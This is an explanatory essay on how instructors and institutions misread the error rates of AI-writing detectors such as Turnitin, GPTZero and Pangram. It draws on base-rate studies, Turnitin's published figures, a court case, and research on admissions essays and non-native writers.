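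People do much better when the diagram already contains the results. Fenwick and colleagues describe a study by Kunzelmann and colleagues in which advanced medical students only had to find the right probability or frequency in a completed diagram. They succeeded 73% of the time with one type of probability diagram and 80% with the natural-frequency version. Their medical training probably helped, but the results suggest that a notice should give readers the calculated result.

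Short training works too, and people remember it better when it uses counts. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer taught some people to put probabilities into Bayes' rule and others to draw grids or trees of natural frequencies. Right after training, about 60% of answers were correct in the first group and 75–90% in the second. Five weeks later, the first group had dropped to about 20%, while the second was still doing well. People who had learned the rule and were offered a reward for remembering it stayed at about 70%, and some said they had practised.

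Doctors can also learn the method. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* reports that 21% of 160 gynaecologists could work out what a positive mammogram meant before training in natural frequencies, and 87% could afterwards. In a study by Kurzenhäuser and Hoffrage, 47% of medical students taught to use natural frequencies in a one-hour tutorial solved the problem two months later, compared with 16% of those taught the formula. A university could include a similar tutorial in staff training, but a platform can't train everyone who might see a label, so people need to be able to understand its notice without training.

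### The same problem with a classifier

Mike and Hazzan brought the Harvard problem closer to AI detection by replacing the medical test with a machine-learning classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. Their participants were taking introductory machine-learning courses. In the first phase, 98 people read about a program that recognises every photo of a lion but also flags 5% of photos of other animals. One photo in 1,000 shows a lion. The question was how likely a flagged photo is to show a lion. As in the original problem, the answer is about 2%.

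In the second phase, a new group of 153 people answered the lion question and another about diseased tomato plants. The tomato question had the same answer but gave the rates as "5 out of 100 healthy bushes" and "1 out of 1,000 bushes".

| Participants | Lions, percentages (phase 1) | Lions, percentages (phase 2) | Tomatoes, frequencies (phase 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and engineering undergraduates | 20 of 51 (39%) | 42 of 68 (62%) | 47 of 68 (69%) |
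| Social science and digital humanities researchers | 13 of 21 (62%) | 26 of 51 (51%) | 33 of 51 (65%) |
| High school computer science teachers | 5 of 26 (19%) | 9 of 34 (26%) | 8 of 34 (24%) |
| Everyone | 38 of 98 (39%) | 77 of 153 (50%) | 88 of 153 (58%) |

In the first phase, 32% of participants chose 95%, the answer you get by subtracting the false positive rate from 100%. According to the paper's abstract, about a third of students failed because they neglected the base rate, but between 42% and 61% of answers were wrong, depending on the question. The schoolteachers did worst, although they taught computer science and were studying machine learning at the time.

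The study is better evidence that people misjudge classifiers than that frequencies help. Everyone chose from seven options, one of which was "about 2%", so some people could have guessed correctly or recognised the answer. People in the second phase saw both questions, and one may have helped them with the other. The difference between the two questions was not statistically significant in any of the three groups. The tomato question also didn't use natural frequencies in the strict sense, because it took one count from 100 healthy bushes and the other from 1,000 bushes of all kinds, so readers still had to put them on the same scale.

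### A detector notice in two formats

Suppose that a university uses the detector from the earlier example and knows that 2% of its essays are AI-made. It could send instructors this notice with each flagged essay:

> Our detector flagged this essay. It flags 95% of AI-written essays and 1% of human-written essays. About 2% of the essays we check are AI-written.

The notice is accurate and contains everything an instructor needs to work out the chance that the flag is right. But the medical research suggests that few instructors would manage it, and the 95% at the start is an inviting wrong answer. With natural frequencies, the notice could read:

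> Our detector flagged this essay. Out of every 10,000 essays we check, about 200 are AI-written, and the detector flags 190 of them. People wrote the other 9,800, and the detector flags 98 of those. So people wrote 98 of every 288 flagged essays, or about one in three.

The last two sentences matter most. Without them, an instructor could turn the counts back into percentages, as half of the Regensburg students did. They also put the number of honest writers next to the number of correct flags, so the instructor doesn't have to subtract. A small diagram of 288 dots, with 98 in a different colour, could show the same split. The wording comes from medicine and hasn't been tested on instructors, so its effect on them is unknown.

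The notice shouldn't replace the counts with "95 out of 100 AI-written essays and 1 out of 100 human-written essays". That version sounds friendlier than percentages, but the instructor still has to do the same calculation.

### When nobody knows the base rate

The second notice depends on knowing that 200 in every 10,000 essays are AI-written, and a real university would seldom know that figure. Doctors have this problem less often because researchers measure how common many diseases are, but doctors still need the figure for the right group of patients. *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* discusses a screening test for mild cognitive impairment with 80% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate. The condition affects just over 1% of the whole population but about 5% of people over 60. About 14% of positive results would be right at a prevalence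 of 1%, and about 46% at 5%.

Clinicians can also misjudge probabilities when published figures are available. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants overestimated the chance of disease in four common primary care situations, both before and after the test result.

A university has less to go on, because student surveys don't show how many essays contain AI text, and the share probably differs between take-home essays and those written under supervision. The university could try to work backwards from its flags:

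base rate = (share of essays flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)

If the detector flags 288 of 10,000 essays, the estimated base rate is (2.88% − 1%) ÷ (95% − 1%), or 2%. But this estimate depends heavily on the false positive rate. If the detector wrongly flags 2% of this university's human essays instead of 1%, the estimated base rate falls to just under 1%, and only about 90 of the 288 flags are right, not 190. The university would have to measure the false positive rate on its own students' work before it could trust the estimate.

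Until it has done that, an honest notice has to give more than one scenario:

> Our detector flagged this essay. We don't know how many of the essays we check are AI-written. If 200 in every 10,000 are, a person wrote about one in three of the essays we flag. If 1,200 in every 10,000 are, a person wrote about one in 14.

This notice takes more effort to understand, and an instructor who already suspects the student may notice only the second scenario. More simply, the university could state a minimum base rate that it can defend and the largest share of flagged essays that could then be honest work. If at least 2% of essays are AI-written, no more than about one flagged essay in three is honest work. For a detector with a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, the same minimum gives no more than about one in 200. The instructor then needs to know only whether 2% is a reasonable minimum for her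 course.

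## Turnitin: a share of the text read as a chance of cheating

Turnitin added an AI detector to its plagiarism-checking software in April 2023. In a white paper on the detector, Turnitin (2024) reported that it had checked more than 250 million papers by June 2024. For each paper, instructors see the percentage of sentences that the detector attributes to AI. This is not the chance that a machine wrote the paper or that the student cheated, but some university guides describe it as a chance, and some instructors have treated it as proof.

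The evidence here is about a text detector, unlike the experiments on rain forecasts and medical tests. However, it comes from company posts, university guides and disciplinary cases, so it shows that people misread the score but not how many do.

### How sentences become a percentage

The white paper describes the version of the detector in use in 2024. The detector slides a window of about five to ten sentences across the submitted text, moving one sentence at a time, and a neural network gives each window a number between 0 and 1. Most sentences fall inside several windows, so the detector gives each sentence a weighted average of its windows' numbers. If that average is above a threshold, the sentence counts as AI. The percentage is the share of sentences that count as AI.

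Turnitin changed the model for English papers in October 2026 to make it more accurate at the points where a text switches between human and AI writing. The new model scores each sentence in the context of the surrounding text, but the last step is the same as before. The detector skips headings, lists, references, tables and code, so a score of 50% on a lab report full of tables could refer to 10 sentences out of 20.

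The threshold discards information about the model's confidence. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and two essays have 40 sentences each. In the first essay, ten sentences score 0.99 and 30 score 0.01, so the report shows 25%. In the second, 36 sentences score 0.55 and four score 0.45, so the report shows 90%. The second essay looks much worse, although the scores are stronger evidence of machine writing in the first.

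Some university guides blur the difference between the share of a text flagged as AI-written and the chance that the student used AI. The University of Wisconsin–Superior's *Canvas* guide for staff says that a higher score means the student is more likely to have used AI. Further down, it describes the score as an average of segment scores, and then as a sign that some percentage of the text came from AI. Oregon State University's *Turnitin AI Detection Disabled* (2023) describes the score as a best guess at the "likelihood of AI-generated passages".

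A paper that scores 90% is probably more likely to involve AI use than one that scores 15%, because Turnitin has found that false positives are more common at low scores. But the 90% is the share of the text that Turnitin flagged as AI-written, not the chance that the writer used AI.

### Two error rates

Turnitin has published error rates of under 1% for documents and about 4% for sentences. People easily confuse the two, partly because of the company's wording.

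The document rate is the share of fully human papers that score above 20%. Turnitin usually describes it as the false positive rate "for documents with over 20% of AI writing", which sounds as if fewer than 1% of the papers scoring above 20% are human work. The white paper reports that the company measured this rate by running the detector on 719,877 student papers written before 2019, when students had no AI writing tools, and 0.51% of them scored above 20%.

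Turnitin's own statistics also allow a rough estimate of how many flagged papers are human work. Turnitin (2023) reported in May, seven weeks after the launch, that 9.6% of the 38.5 million papers checked so far had scored above 20%. That is 96 of every 1,000 papers. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of human papers, at most 10 of those 96, or about one in ten, were human work.

The share of wrong flags has probably fallen since, because more students use AI. According to Times Higher Education's *AI usage higher among American students, finds Turnitin* (2026), 19.4% of papers from US institutions had scores above 80%. At that rate, at least 194 of every 1,000 papers would be flagged. With the same 1% error rate, at most 10 of those flags would be wrong, or about one in 19 on average across many courses.

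Turnitin explained in the 2023 post that about four of every 100 sentences the detector highlights may be human-written. The company calls this figure of about 4% a false positive rate, but it is a share of highlighted sentences, not of human sentences. Turnitin later measured the share of sentences in human papers that the detector got wrong, and found 0.42% for the first version of the detector and 0.33% for its successor. The company has therefore published two "sentence-level false positive rates" for the first version, one about ten times the other.

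Anyone who applies the 4% sentence rate to whole papers overstates the risk to honest students. ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet* mentions the sentence rate but omits the document rate, so a reader could easily take 4% as the share of students wrongly accused. *AI detection is guessing students pay the price*, in the student newspaper BCC Current, attributes a 4% rate to New York University and concludes that one in 25 student papers would be marked as AI-written. If that number came from Turnitin's sentence rate, the conclusion is about four times too high even by the company's upper limit for whole papers.

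The 4% is an average that comes mostly from papers that do contain AI text. Applying it to the highlighted sentences in every paper is the opposite mistake, because in a fully human paper every highlighted sentence is an error. In Turnitin's data, 54% of the wrongly highlighted sentences were right next to real AI writing, 26% were two sentences away and 10% were three away. The remaining 10% were not near any.

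An instructor also can't rule out that 20 highlighted sentences are all mistakes just because each has only a 4% chance of being one, since the mistakes aren't independent. If every sentence in a 100-sentence human paper had a separate 0.33% chance of being wrongly highlighted, the paper would practically never collect the 20 errors needed to reach the 20% threshold. In Turnitin's test, about one human paper in 200 reached it, so the errors must come in clusters. We would expect clusters because the scored windows overlap and a writer's style can be the same throughout a paper.

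Neither rate covers errors in how much AI text the detector reports in a partly AI-written paper. *Understanding false positives within our AI writing detection capabilities*, a post by Chechitelli, Turnitin's chief product officer, defines a false positive as fully human text that the detector identifies as AI. If a student used a chatbot for one paragraph and got a score of 60%, the paper wouldn't count as an error in the document rate.

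### From an asterisk to a hidden number

Turnitin has twice changed how it shows low scores. It first did so in May 2023, after instructors and administrators complained about false positives. The company acknowledged that real-world results differed from those in its laboratory. It ran 800,000 academic texts from before ChatGPT through the detector and found more false positives among papers with scores below 20%. It still showed those scores but added an asterisk to mark them as less reliable.

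Turnitin had considered hiding the low scores. The educators it consulted consistently disliked the idea, because it would give them less information and less chance to use their academic judgement. In the same update, Turnitin raised the minimum length for a paper from 150 to 300 words. It also changed how it combined the scores of the first and last few sentences, where false positives had been more common than in the rest of the paper. Introductions and conclusions are often generic, according to the release notes in Turnitin's *AI writing detection model*.

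In its 2023 post, Turnitin also wrote that educators struggled to interpret the numbers, and it responded by explaining the two error rates separately. It added that teachers were unsure what to do once they had found AI writing. The company gave no figures for either problem.

In July 2024 it hid the low scores after all. According to Turnitin's *Using the AI Writing Report*, instructors now see one of three results for a paper that the detector has processed:

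| Result of the check | Number shown | Sentences highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| No AI text detected | 0% | none |
| 1% to 19% | *% | none |
| 20% to 100% | the percentage | yes |

Turnitin's *Why is the AI Writing Detection report score showing as \*%?* confirms that reports still showed \*% in place of a low score in 2026. Reports from before July 2024 may still show the number, so two instructors with similar papers can see different results.

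Hiding the number prevents an instructor from treating an unreliable 12% as a measurement, but it also means that one more suspect sentence can abruptly change the report. In a paper of 50 sentences, nine suspect sentences produce an asterisk and no highlights, while ten produce "20%" and ten highlighted sentences. Because a paper with no suspect sentences gets 0%, an instructor who sees *% learns that the detector flagged something but not where, so she has nothing to check. The teachers who objected in 2023 had a reasonable complaint, although their alternative was to see numbers that were wrong more often.

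In July 2024, Turnitin began separating AI-generated text from AI-generated text that a paraphrasing tool had reworded, which it highlighted in purple. In August 2026 it simplified the report by merging the two into one category with one colour. Instructors can no longer confuse the two categories, but the main percentage still means the same thing.

### Right about AI use, wrong about the amount

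A detector can correctly flag that a student used AI but misjudge how much. Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026) describes a test in which Lucky Atamhenwan, a Central Queensland University academic who also founded an AI company, ran 81 essays through Turnitin. Some were written entirely by humans, some entirely by ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini, and others combined human and AI text in proportions he knew.

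Turnitin flagged none of the fully human essays, but its percentages for the mixed essays were much less reliable. The score was often too high when the true AI share was between 15% and 40%, and consistently too low when the share was between 70% and 100%.

Part of this pattern comes from the scale. Turnitin shows no number between 1% and 19%, so any positive score for an essay with a true share of 15% is too high. An essay that is 100% AI can only get a score that is correct or too low. Turnitin's design probably adds to both errors. The detector tends to highlight human sentences next to AI ones, which would inflate the score of an essay with a few AI passages. It also uses a cautious threshold that misses some AI text. According to the company's help page, a paper with a score of 50% could contain as much as 65% AI writing.

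The University of Kansas's *Why you should use caution with AI detectors* gives instructors a margin of 15 points in either direction, so a score of 50 could mean that AI wrote anywhere from 35% to 65% of the text. Turnitin warns only that the true share may be higher than the score. Atamhenwan's results suggest that instructors should also allow for a lower share, at least for essays with a small amount of AI text.

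Errors in these directions push scores towards the middle of the scale. A student who used AI for a quarter of an essay could get 40%, and one who used it for nearly all of an essay could get 70%. An instructor who sets penalties in proportion to the score would be too harsh with the first student and too lenient with the second.

The test is small and provides little evidence about false positives. Even if all 81 essays had been written by humans and none had been flagged, the true false positive rate could still be up to about 4%. Josh Johnston, Turnitin's vice-president of AI, replied that scores did rise with the amount of AI text, and that artificial mixtures might not behave like real student work. Atamhenwan's test came before the October 2026 update, which Turnitin designed for mixed papers, so the current errors could be smaller.

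### How a share becomes a verdict

Instructors can't tell from a percentage alone when to act, so many people set a cut-off. Atamhenwan suggests treating a score above 60% as one key indicator, alongside the university's policies and how open the student has been. The score is a reasonable guide to which papers need a closer look first. But a cut-off depends only on how much of the text is rated as AI-written, so it catches a student who was allowed to use a chatbot throughout an essay and misses one who pasted a forbidden page into a three-page essay.

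A teacher can use a cut-off just to choose which essays to examine. NPR's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI* describes John Grady, a teacher near Cleveland who runs every essay through GPTZero. If GPTZero shows a likelihood above 50%, he checks the revision history to see how long the student spent writing, and then talks to the student.

A score can also lead directly to a penalty. In Maryland, a teacher lowered 17-year-old Ailsa Ostovitz's grade after an unnamed detector showed a 30.76% probability that she had used AI, which, taken literally, meant she probably hadn't. Her mother told NPR that the teacher no longer believed Ostovitz had used AI after a meeting two months later.

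The University of Melbourne's *Turnitin’s AI writing detection tool* calls it an "erroneous assumption" that high scores automatically lead to allegations. That may accurately describe Melbourne's own practice, but court records show how much weight a score has carried elsewhere.

In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026), Judge Marber of the New York Supreme Court reviewed one such case. In November 2024 Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University, submitted an essay for a course on world civilization. He has autism, and a tutor from the university's support programme had helped him. Turnitin gave the essay a score of 100%. His professor concluded that AI had produced the essay, gave it a zero and reported him to the academic integrity officer. The report named Grammarly, a writing assistant, as the tool.

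Newby denied using AI to write the essay. His parents had run it through two other detectors, and he told the officer that these showed "a 0% chance" of AI writing. The officer found him responsible and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. The professor then told Newby by email that he had expected the officer's team to make its own decision, and encouraged him to contest the finding. Newby appealed, and the same officer rejected the appeal.

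The 100% in this case was the share of evaluated sentences that scored above the detector's threshold, but "100% AI" is easy to read as "certainly AI". Newby's 0% was a chance, so the two numbers were on different scales, even though they pointed to opposite conclusions. Grammarly's role needed its own investigation. The professor reported that Newby had admitted using it but denied that AI had fabricated the essay. According to Turnitin, Grammarly's spelling and grammar corrections usually don't set off the detector, but its text-generating features probably do.

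Marber annulled the finding in January 2026 and ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record. She held that the professor's email undermined the accusation. She also found that the university had denied Newby an adviser of his choice, ignored the results from the other detectors and offered no real appeal, because the same person decided both the case and the appeal. She didn't rule on whether AI had written the essay or on how accurate Turnitin is. Newby's sanction had been a workshop, and EdScoop reports that his family spent more than $100,000 on legal costs to overturn it.

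### 750 papers a year, or one student's 40 essays

Vanderbilt University switched the detector off in August 2023. Vanderbilt's *Guidance on AI detection and why we're disabling Turnitin's AI detector* (2023) gives as one reason an estimate that the detector could have wrongly flagged 1% of the 75,000 papers from 2022, or about 750, if it had existed then.

It was safe to assume that people had written nearly all the papers from 2022, because ChatGPT came out only at the end of that November. That assumption is no longer safe for newer papers. Turnitin (2026) reported that about 15% of essays submitted since October 2025 had scored above 80%, compared with about 3% when the detector was launched.

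Suppose that AI wrote a fifth of the 75,000 papers. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of the 60,000 human-written ones, that would be 600 papers, so the number of students at risk would hardly change. But a flag would be much more likely to be correct. At the 91% sensitivity that Turnitin reported in its white paper, there would be about 13,650 correct flags and 600 wrong ones. About 4% of flags would be wrong, whereas in 2022 almost all of them would have been.

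The 1% is also the company's upper limit. With the 0.5% rate from the white paper, Vanderbilt's estimate would have been about 375.

For students, the risk adds up over a degree. A student who writes 40 essays without AI has a 99% chance of escaping a false flag on each one. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%

With a 0.5% rate, the figure is about 18%. Either is far higher than most people would guess from hearing "under 1%".

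But the errors probably aren't independent. Turnitin says false positives can come from repetitive text, text with little variation in structure, and paraphrase that adds no new ideas. A student who writes that way in one essay is likely to do so in the next. If a tenth of students had a 10% risk on every essay and the rest had none, the overall false positive rate would still be 1%, but only about 10% of students would get at least one false flag in 40 essays. Nearly everyone in the at-risk tenth would get one, and they would average four each. The 33% figure would then overstate the risk for most students and greatly understate it for that tenth.

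This matters when an instructor finds several flags against one student. Buckley, in *‘Why would I cheat’*, reported the case of Kelsey Auman, a student at the University at Buffalo's School of Public Health. By her account, three of her assignments, dating back to February, had scores of 60%, 67% and 97%, but she heard about the problem only in April. She gave her professor screenshots of her browser history to show how she had researched the work. She was cleared and graduated in May.

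An instructor who sees three flags on similar work by the same student should count them as little more than one piece of evidence, unless she has reason to think the errors are unrelated. If false flags were independent and had a 1% chance each, an honest student would get three in a row one time in a million, and an instructor might consider the matter settled. But if something about the student's style raised the chance to 50% for each assignment, it would happen one time in eight.

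### A conversation with the student

Turnitin's answer to cases like these is that the score should start an inquiry, not decide it. Johnston described it to Times Higher Education as "a kick-off to a conversation". In *Understanding the false positive rate for sentences of our AI writing detection*, Chechitelli tells instructors to use the highlighted sentences "to initiate a conversation, not to draw a conclusion". The current help pages warn them not to use the score as the sole basis for action against a student. Investigators must accept a disclaimer before seeing AI scores in a related authorship report, according to a copy of the January 2026 release notes in Mount Marty University's *Turnitin Product Release Notes*.

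Turnitin hasn't always sounded so cautious. In a post on false positives from around the detector's launch, Chechitelli wrote that "if we say there's AI writing, we're very sure there is". She also told instructors to plan for false positives and give students the benefit of the doubt, but an instructor who remembered only the first message would see little to discuss.

The University at Buffalo follows Turnitin's advice in principle. Its standard of proof is a preponderance of the evidence, meaning misconduct must be more likely than not, and it requires instructors to have evidence beyond the detector's result. The extra evidence is useful even if only about one flag in 19 falls on human work, a rate that would make AI use much more likely than not when a paper is flagged. That rate is an average across US institutions and may not fit a particular course or a student with an unusual style.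 It also concerns only whether AI wrote some of the text. Turnitin's totals include assignments for which the teacher allowed or even required AI, so a correct flag may involve no misconduct.

The conversation also places a burden on the student. Auman asked how she was supposed to "prove a negative", and said she didn't know what she would have done without her browser history. Kansas recommends that instructors first compare the paper with the student's earlier work, then ask the student to explain the argument and the writing process, and offer a second attempt if doubts remain. Unlike a simple denial, these steps produce evidence that doesn't depend on the detector.

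An instructor who knows that 60% is the share of sentences flagged, not the chance that the student cheated, can do more than ask whether the student cheated. She can go through the highlighted passages with the student and ask how each one came about. Turnitin now lets instructors share the report with students. The edges of the highlighted passages are the least reliable part, so it makes sense to ask about whole paragraphs instead of single sentences.

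## University admissions essays: which false positive rate applies

Turnitin estimated its false positive rate from student papers that predate AI writing tools. Independent researchers have used the same method to test two other detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on application essays submitted to an American university. They found false positive rates from under 0.1% to 2.8%, depending mainly on which of the detector's verdicts they counted as "AI".

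These studies measured how often text detectors are wrong, not how people read the results. They matter here because a reader who hears a single rate, such as "under 1%", can easily apply it to a tool, kind of text or group of writers for which nobody has measured it.

### Essays from before ChatGPT

In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) analysed 7,462 applications to a master's programme in public policy from 2020 to 2025. Each application contains about five essays of 250 to 500 words. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, one day before that year's deadline, so hardly anyone could have used it in the first three rounds. If a detector flags an essay from those rounds, it is almost certainly wrong. The older essays also closely match the newer ones, because the programme kept its length limits and substantially changed only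 one of its questions.

Private essays in a university's files are also unlikely to be in a language model's training data, so they avoid a problem with published text. In NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026), the computer scientist Chris Callison-Burch explains that many detectors measure how predictable a passage is to a language model, and that text from the model's training data is unusually predictable. That could be why one detector reported 98.7% confidence that a machine had written a passage from a 2019 book by the science blogger Janelle Shane.

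GPTZero labels each document "AI", "human" or "mixed", whichever it rates most probable, and grades its confidence as low, medium or high. Pangram uses similar labels but gives no confidence grade for the whole document. The table shows false positive rates for the 2020, 2021 and 2022 rounds under different rules.

| Verdicts counted as AI | Essays wrongly flagged (2020 / 2021 / 2022) | Applicants with at least one essay wrongly flagged (2020 / 2021 / 2022) |
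|---|---|---|
| GPTZero "AI", high confidence | 0.1% / 0.1% / 0.3% | 0.7% / 0.5% / 1.4% |
| GPTZero "AI", any confidence | 0.3% / 0.3% / 0.4% | 1.7% / 1.3% / 1.8% |
| GPTZero "AI" or "mixed", high confidence | 0.8% / 0.6% / 1.0% | 4.0% / 2.9% / 4.3% |
| GPTZero "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.4% / 1.0% / 1.6% | 6.4% / 4.7% / 6.8% |
| Pangram "AI" | 0.0% / 0.1% / 0.1% | 0.2% / 0.4% / 0.5% |
| Pangram "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4% / 1.6% / 2.8% | 6.3% / 7.2% / 11.9% |

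Going from GPTZero's strictest rule to its loosest raises the essay-level false positive rate about tenfold. By the rounded figures, it rises 14-fold in 2020, tenfold in 2021 and fivefold in 2022. Most of the increase comes from "mixed" verdicts, which a human essay may get because of a single suspicious passage.

Most of the rates were higher in 2022 than in the two years before, and for Pangram's "AI" and "mixed" verdicts together the rise is too large to be chance. Isley and colleagues assume that hardly any applicants used the language models that existed before ChatGPT. If some did, a few of the 2022 flags were correct, and the true error rate is closer to the figures for 2020 and 2021.

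### From essays to applicants

An applicant with five essays has five chances of a false flag. At GPTZero's loosest setting, the detector wrongly flagged 1.4% of essays in 2020. If the errors were independent, the share of applicants with at least one would be

1 − 0.986⁵ ≈ 7%

The actual figure was 6.4%, so the errors were spread over many applicants. If they had come from a few people with an unusual style, the figure would have been much lower. For Pangram's looser rule in 2022, the same calculation gives 13%, and the actual figure was 11.9%. The gap suggests that some writers got more than one false flag because of their style, as is likely with Turnitin. Coursework in a single subject could show more of this clustering than five short essays on different questions.

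In a programme with 1,000 honest applicants, GPTZero would flag about 5 to 14 of them under the strict rules and about 47 to 68 under the looser ones. Isley and colleagues chose the strict rules for their main analysis because only those kept the average false positive rate for applicants below 1%.

Judging by the earlier error rates, a "mixed" verdict is much less reliable than an "AI" verdict. In the 2025 round, Pangram labelled 23.2% of essays "AI" and another 11.3% "mixed". At the earlier rates, at most 0.1 of the 23.2 points would be errors. Of the 11.3 points, up to 1.4 (about an eighth) could be errors at the 2020 rate, and up to 2.7 (nearly a quarter) at the 2022 rate. An admissions officer who sees only "AI detected" for both labels can't tell which verdict an essay received.

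The way a file is prepared can change a detector's result. Before running the detectors, Isley and colleagues removed formatting marks, headers and the text of the essay questions. This cleaning changed the labels of 1,015 essays, or 2.7%, and 865 of those went from AI to non-AI. The figures cover all six years, so some of the 865 may have been AI-written. Still, an office that uploads the whole document, including the question, shouldn't expect the published error rate.

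### What the old essays can't measure

The method can't measure how much AI text the detectors miss, because nobody knows for certain which essays from after 2022 are AI-generated. Isley and colleagues rely on other studies for evidence that detectors rarely miss fully AI-generated text. They estimate that 56% of applicants in 2025 submitted at least one mainly AI-generated essay, and they think this figure is probably too low.

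Anyone who rejects detectors because of their errors should also consider how often human readers are wrong. The admissions office's readers relied on their own judgement instead of a detector. In an experiment, five of its officers rated up to 100 essays each, half of which GPTZero had classified as AI. The results imply that the officers suspected AI in about a third of the essays that GPTZero had classified as human. The experiment treated GPTZero's classifications as correct, so its mistakes affect this estimate, but at the strict setting they are far too rare to explain a false positive rate of one in three. The officers also gave lower marks to essays they suspected, even after Isley and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the writing.

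### Writers working in a second language

The best-known evidence that detectors are unfair to some writers is now mostly of historical interest. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 practice essays for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The average false positive rate was 61.3% on the TOEFL essays, according to the published figure that Schnell cites, and about 5% on the American essays. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 18 were flagged by all seven detectors and 89 by at least one, so anyone who ran all seven and took a single flag seriously would have suspected almost every TOEFL writer.

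The two sets of essays differed in more than the writers' first language, so Liang and colleagues also tested the effect of changing the essays' wording. When ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the false positive rate fell from 61.3% to about 12%. When it simplified the American essays, the share flagged rose from about 5% to 57%. The detectors were evidently reacting to plain, predictable wording, which is common among people who write in a second language. Most of those detectors used GPT-2, a language model from 2019, so the 61.3% rate is a poor guide to current tools.

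Schnell describes a study in which Jiang and colleagues built detectors specifically for essays from the GRE, a test for admission to graduate school. They reported near-perfect separation of human and ChatGPT essays, with no sign of bias against non-native writers. This is compatible with the bias Liang and colleagues found, because Jiang and colleagues trained and tested their detectors on the same kind of essay, while Liang and colleagues tested general-purpose tools on writing the tools hadn't been tuned for.

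Isley and colleagues didn't find a higher false positive rate for international applicants either, or for those who submitted TOEFL or IELTS scores. With so few errors to compare, they could have missed a modest difference. In 2025, 69% of international applicants had at least one flagged essay, compared with 39% of domestic applicants. Most of that gap probably comes from how much the two groups use AI, since the error rates before ChatGPT were low and showed no clear difference, but a reader could easily mistake it for bias.

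Other recent work still finds differences. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a study by Stowe and colleagues in which sixteen detection systems labelled English learners' essays as AI more often. *Who Writes What* compared writers from across Asia and found that English proficiency affected the accuracy of nearly every detector it tested, although accuracy also depends on how often a detector misses AI text.

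In *Style as a Confound* (2026), Park, Jeong and Kim tested 13 publicly available detectors on manuscripts by non-native academics. The manuscripts came from Wordvice, an editing company that employs one of the three researchers. On those from 2018 to 2022, the false positive rate was below 1% for four detectors, between 17% and 25% for three, and 88% or more for the other six. The study had no native writers for comparison, so it doesn't show how much the writers' language contributed to these rates. It does show that the claim "detectors flag non-native writers" is too general to be useful, because Binoculars flagged almost none of these manuscripts while another detector, Log-rank, flagged all of them.

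### Autistic writers

*The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* tested another common worry, that detectors wrongly flag autistic people's writing more often than other people's. It compared about 60,000 Reddit posts, some from forums for autistic people and the rest from general forums on similar personal topics. The detector flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. Posts in the autism forums tended to be shorter, and the detector flagged short posts more often, so the researchers repeated the test with every post cut to 300 words. The rates were then 1.7% and 1.2%.

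The paper describes the second result as a 50% greater chance of a flag, which amounts to only about five more false flags in every 1,000 posts. The posts from the autism forums were slightly less predictable on average, so the usual explanation, that the writing is more predictable, doesn't fit.

The study identified autistic writers only by the forum they posted in, and some of the newer posts may contain AI text. It used only one detector, which OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise text from GPT-2. The results provide some evidence of a small difference for that tool but none about Turnitin, so they don't show whether autism contributed to the 100% score in Orion Newby's case.

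### Moving the threshold

*Who Writes What* reports that Fast-DetectGPT, an open detector, flags 47% of human texts at a threshold of 0.25, 23% at 0.5, 13% at 0.75 and 1.7% at 0.95. The threshold makes much less difference with the leading commercial tools. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas, whose research BFI summarised, tested detectors on 1,992 human texts from before 2020. GPTZero's false positive rate was 0.7% at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, while Pangram's fell from 0.1% at the lowest threshold to zero at 0.5 and above. These tools give most texts a score close to 0 or 1, so changing the threshold affects few of them. An admissions officer who raises GPTZero's threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 to protect honest applicants may therefore protect nobody, whereas ignoring the "mixed" verdicts would have spared most of those wrongly flagged in the admissions study.

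Jabarian and Imas recommend first deciding on a tolerable false positive rate, which they call a "policy cap", and then choosing a threshold that meets it, as the developers of IdeaLens did. But one group of writers can have a much higher false positive rate even when the average is under the cap, and the institution may not notice unless it checks that group separately.

### Length and genre

Detectors make more errors on short texts. In Jabarian and Imas's data, GPTZero wrongly flagged 2.4% of Amazon reviews, which averaged about 80 words, and none of the résumés, which averaged about 790. Pangram wrongly flagged 0.5% of Amazon reviews, 0.75% of restaurant reviews and none of the novels.

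Some of that difference comes from the thresholds. For each type of text, Jabarian and Imas used the threshold that gave the largest gap between sensitivity and the false positive rate, which gives a wrongful flag the same weight as a miss. For Pangram and restaurant reviews, that threshold was 0.002, which is too low for accusing a writer. At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram produced no false positives on any of the texts.

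Genre can affect the false positive rate even when length stays the same. In 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested three detectors on 495 human passages of about 500 words each, all from before 2022. Originality.ai flagged 10% of the fiction but only about 1% of the blog posts and scientific writing. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the passages. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) also found no false positives from either detector on a separate sample of 200 human texts.

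Pangram and GPTZero also labeled none of Epoch AI's 495 passages "mixed". At the rates in the admissions study, Pangram alone would have labeled about 7 to 14 of them "mixed". Epoch AI used newer versions of both tools, and its passages came from 99 well-known writers, not from applicants. Either difference could explain the better result. An admissions office that relied on Epoch AI's figures could badly underestimate how many honest essays would be labeled "mixed".

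NPR describes a study in the June 2026 issue of the *International Journal for Educational Integrity* that compared four detectors on 160 academic papers. The 40 human-written papers were graduate theses from before ChatGPT. Turnitin, Copyleaks and Pangram gave them an average score of 0%, and GPTZero gave them about 2%. Even if a detector made no errors on 40 papers, its false positive rate could still be about 7%. Turnitin's average also leaves out three human-written papers that got an asterisk instead of a number.

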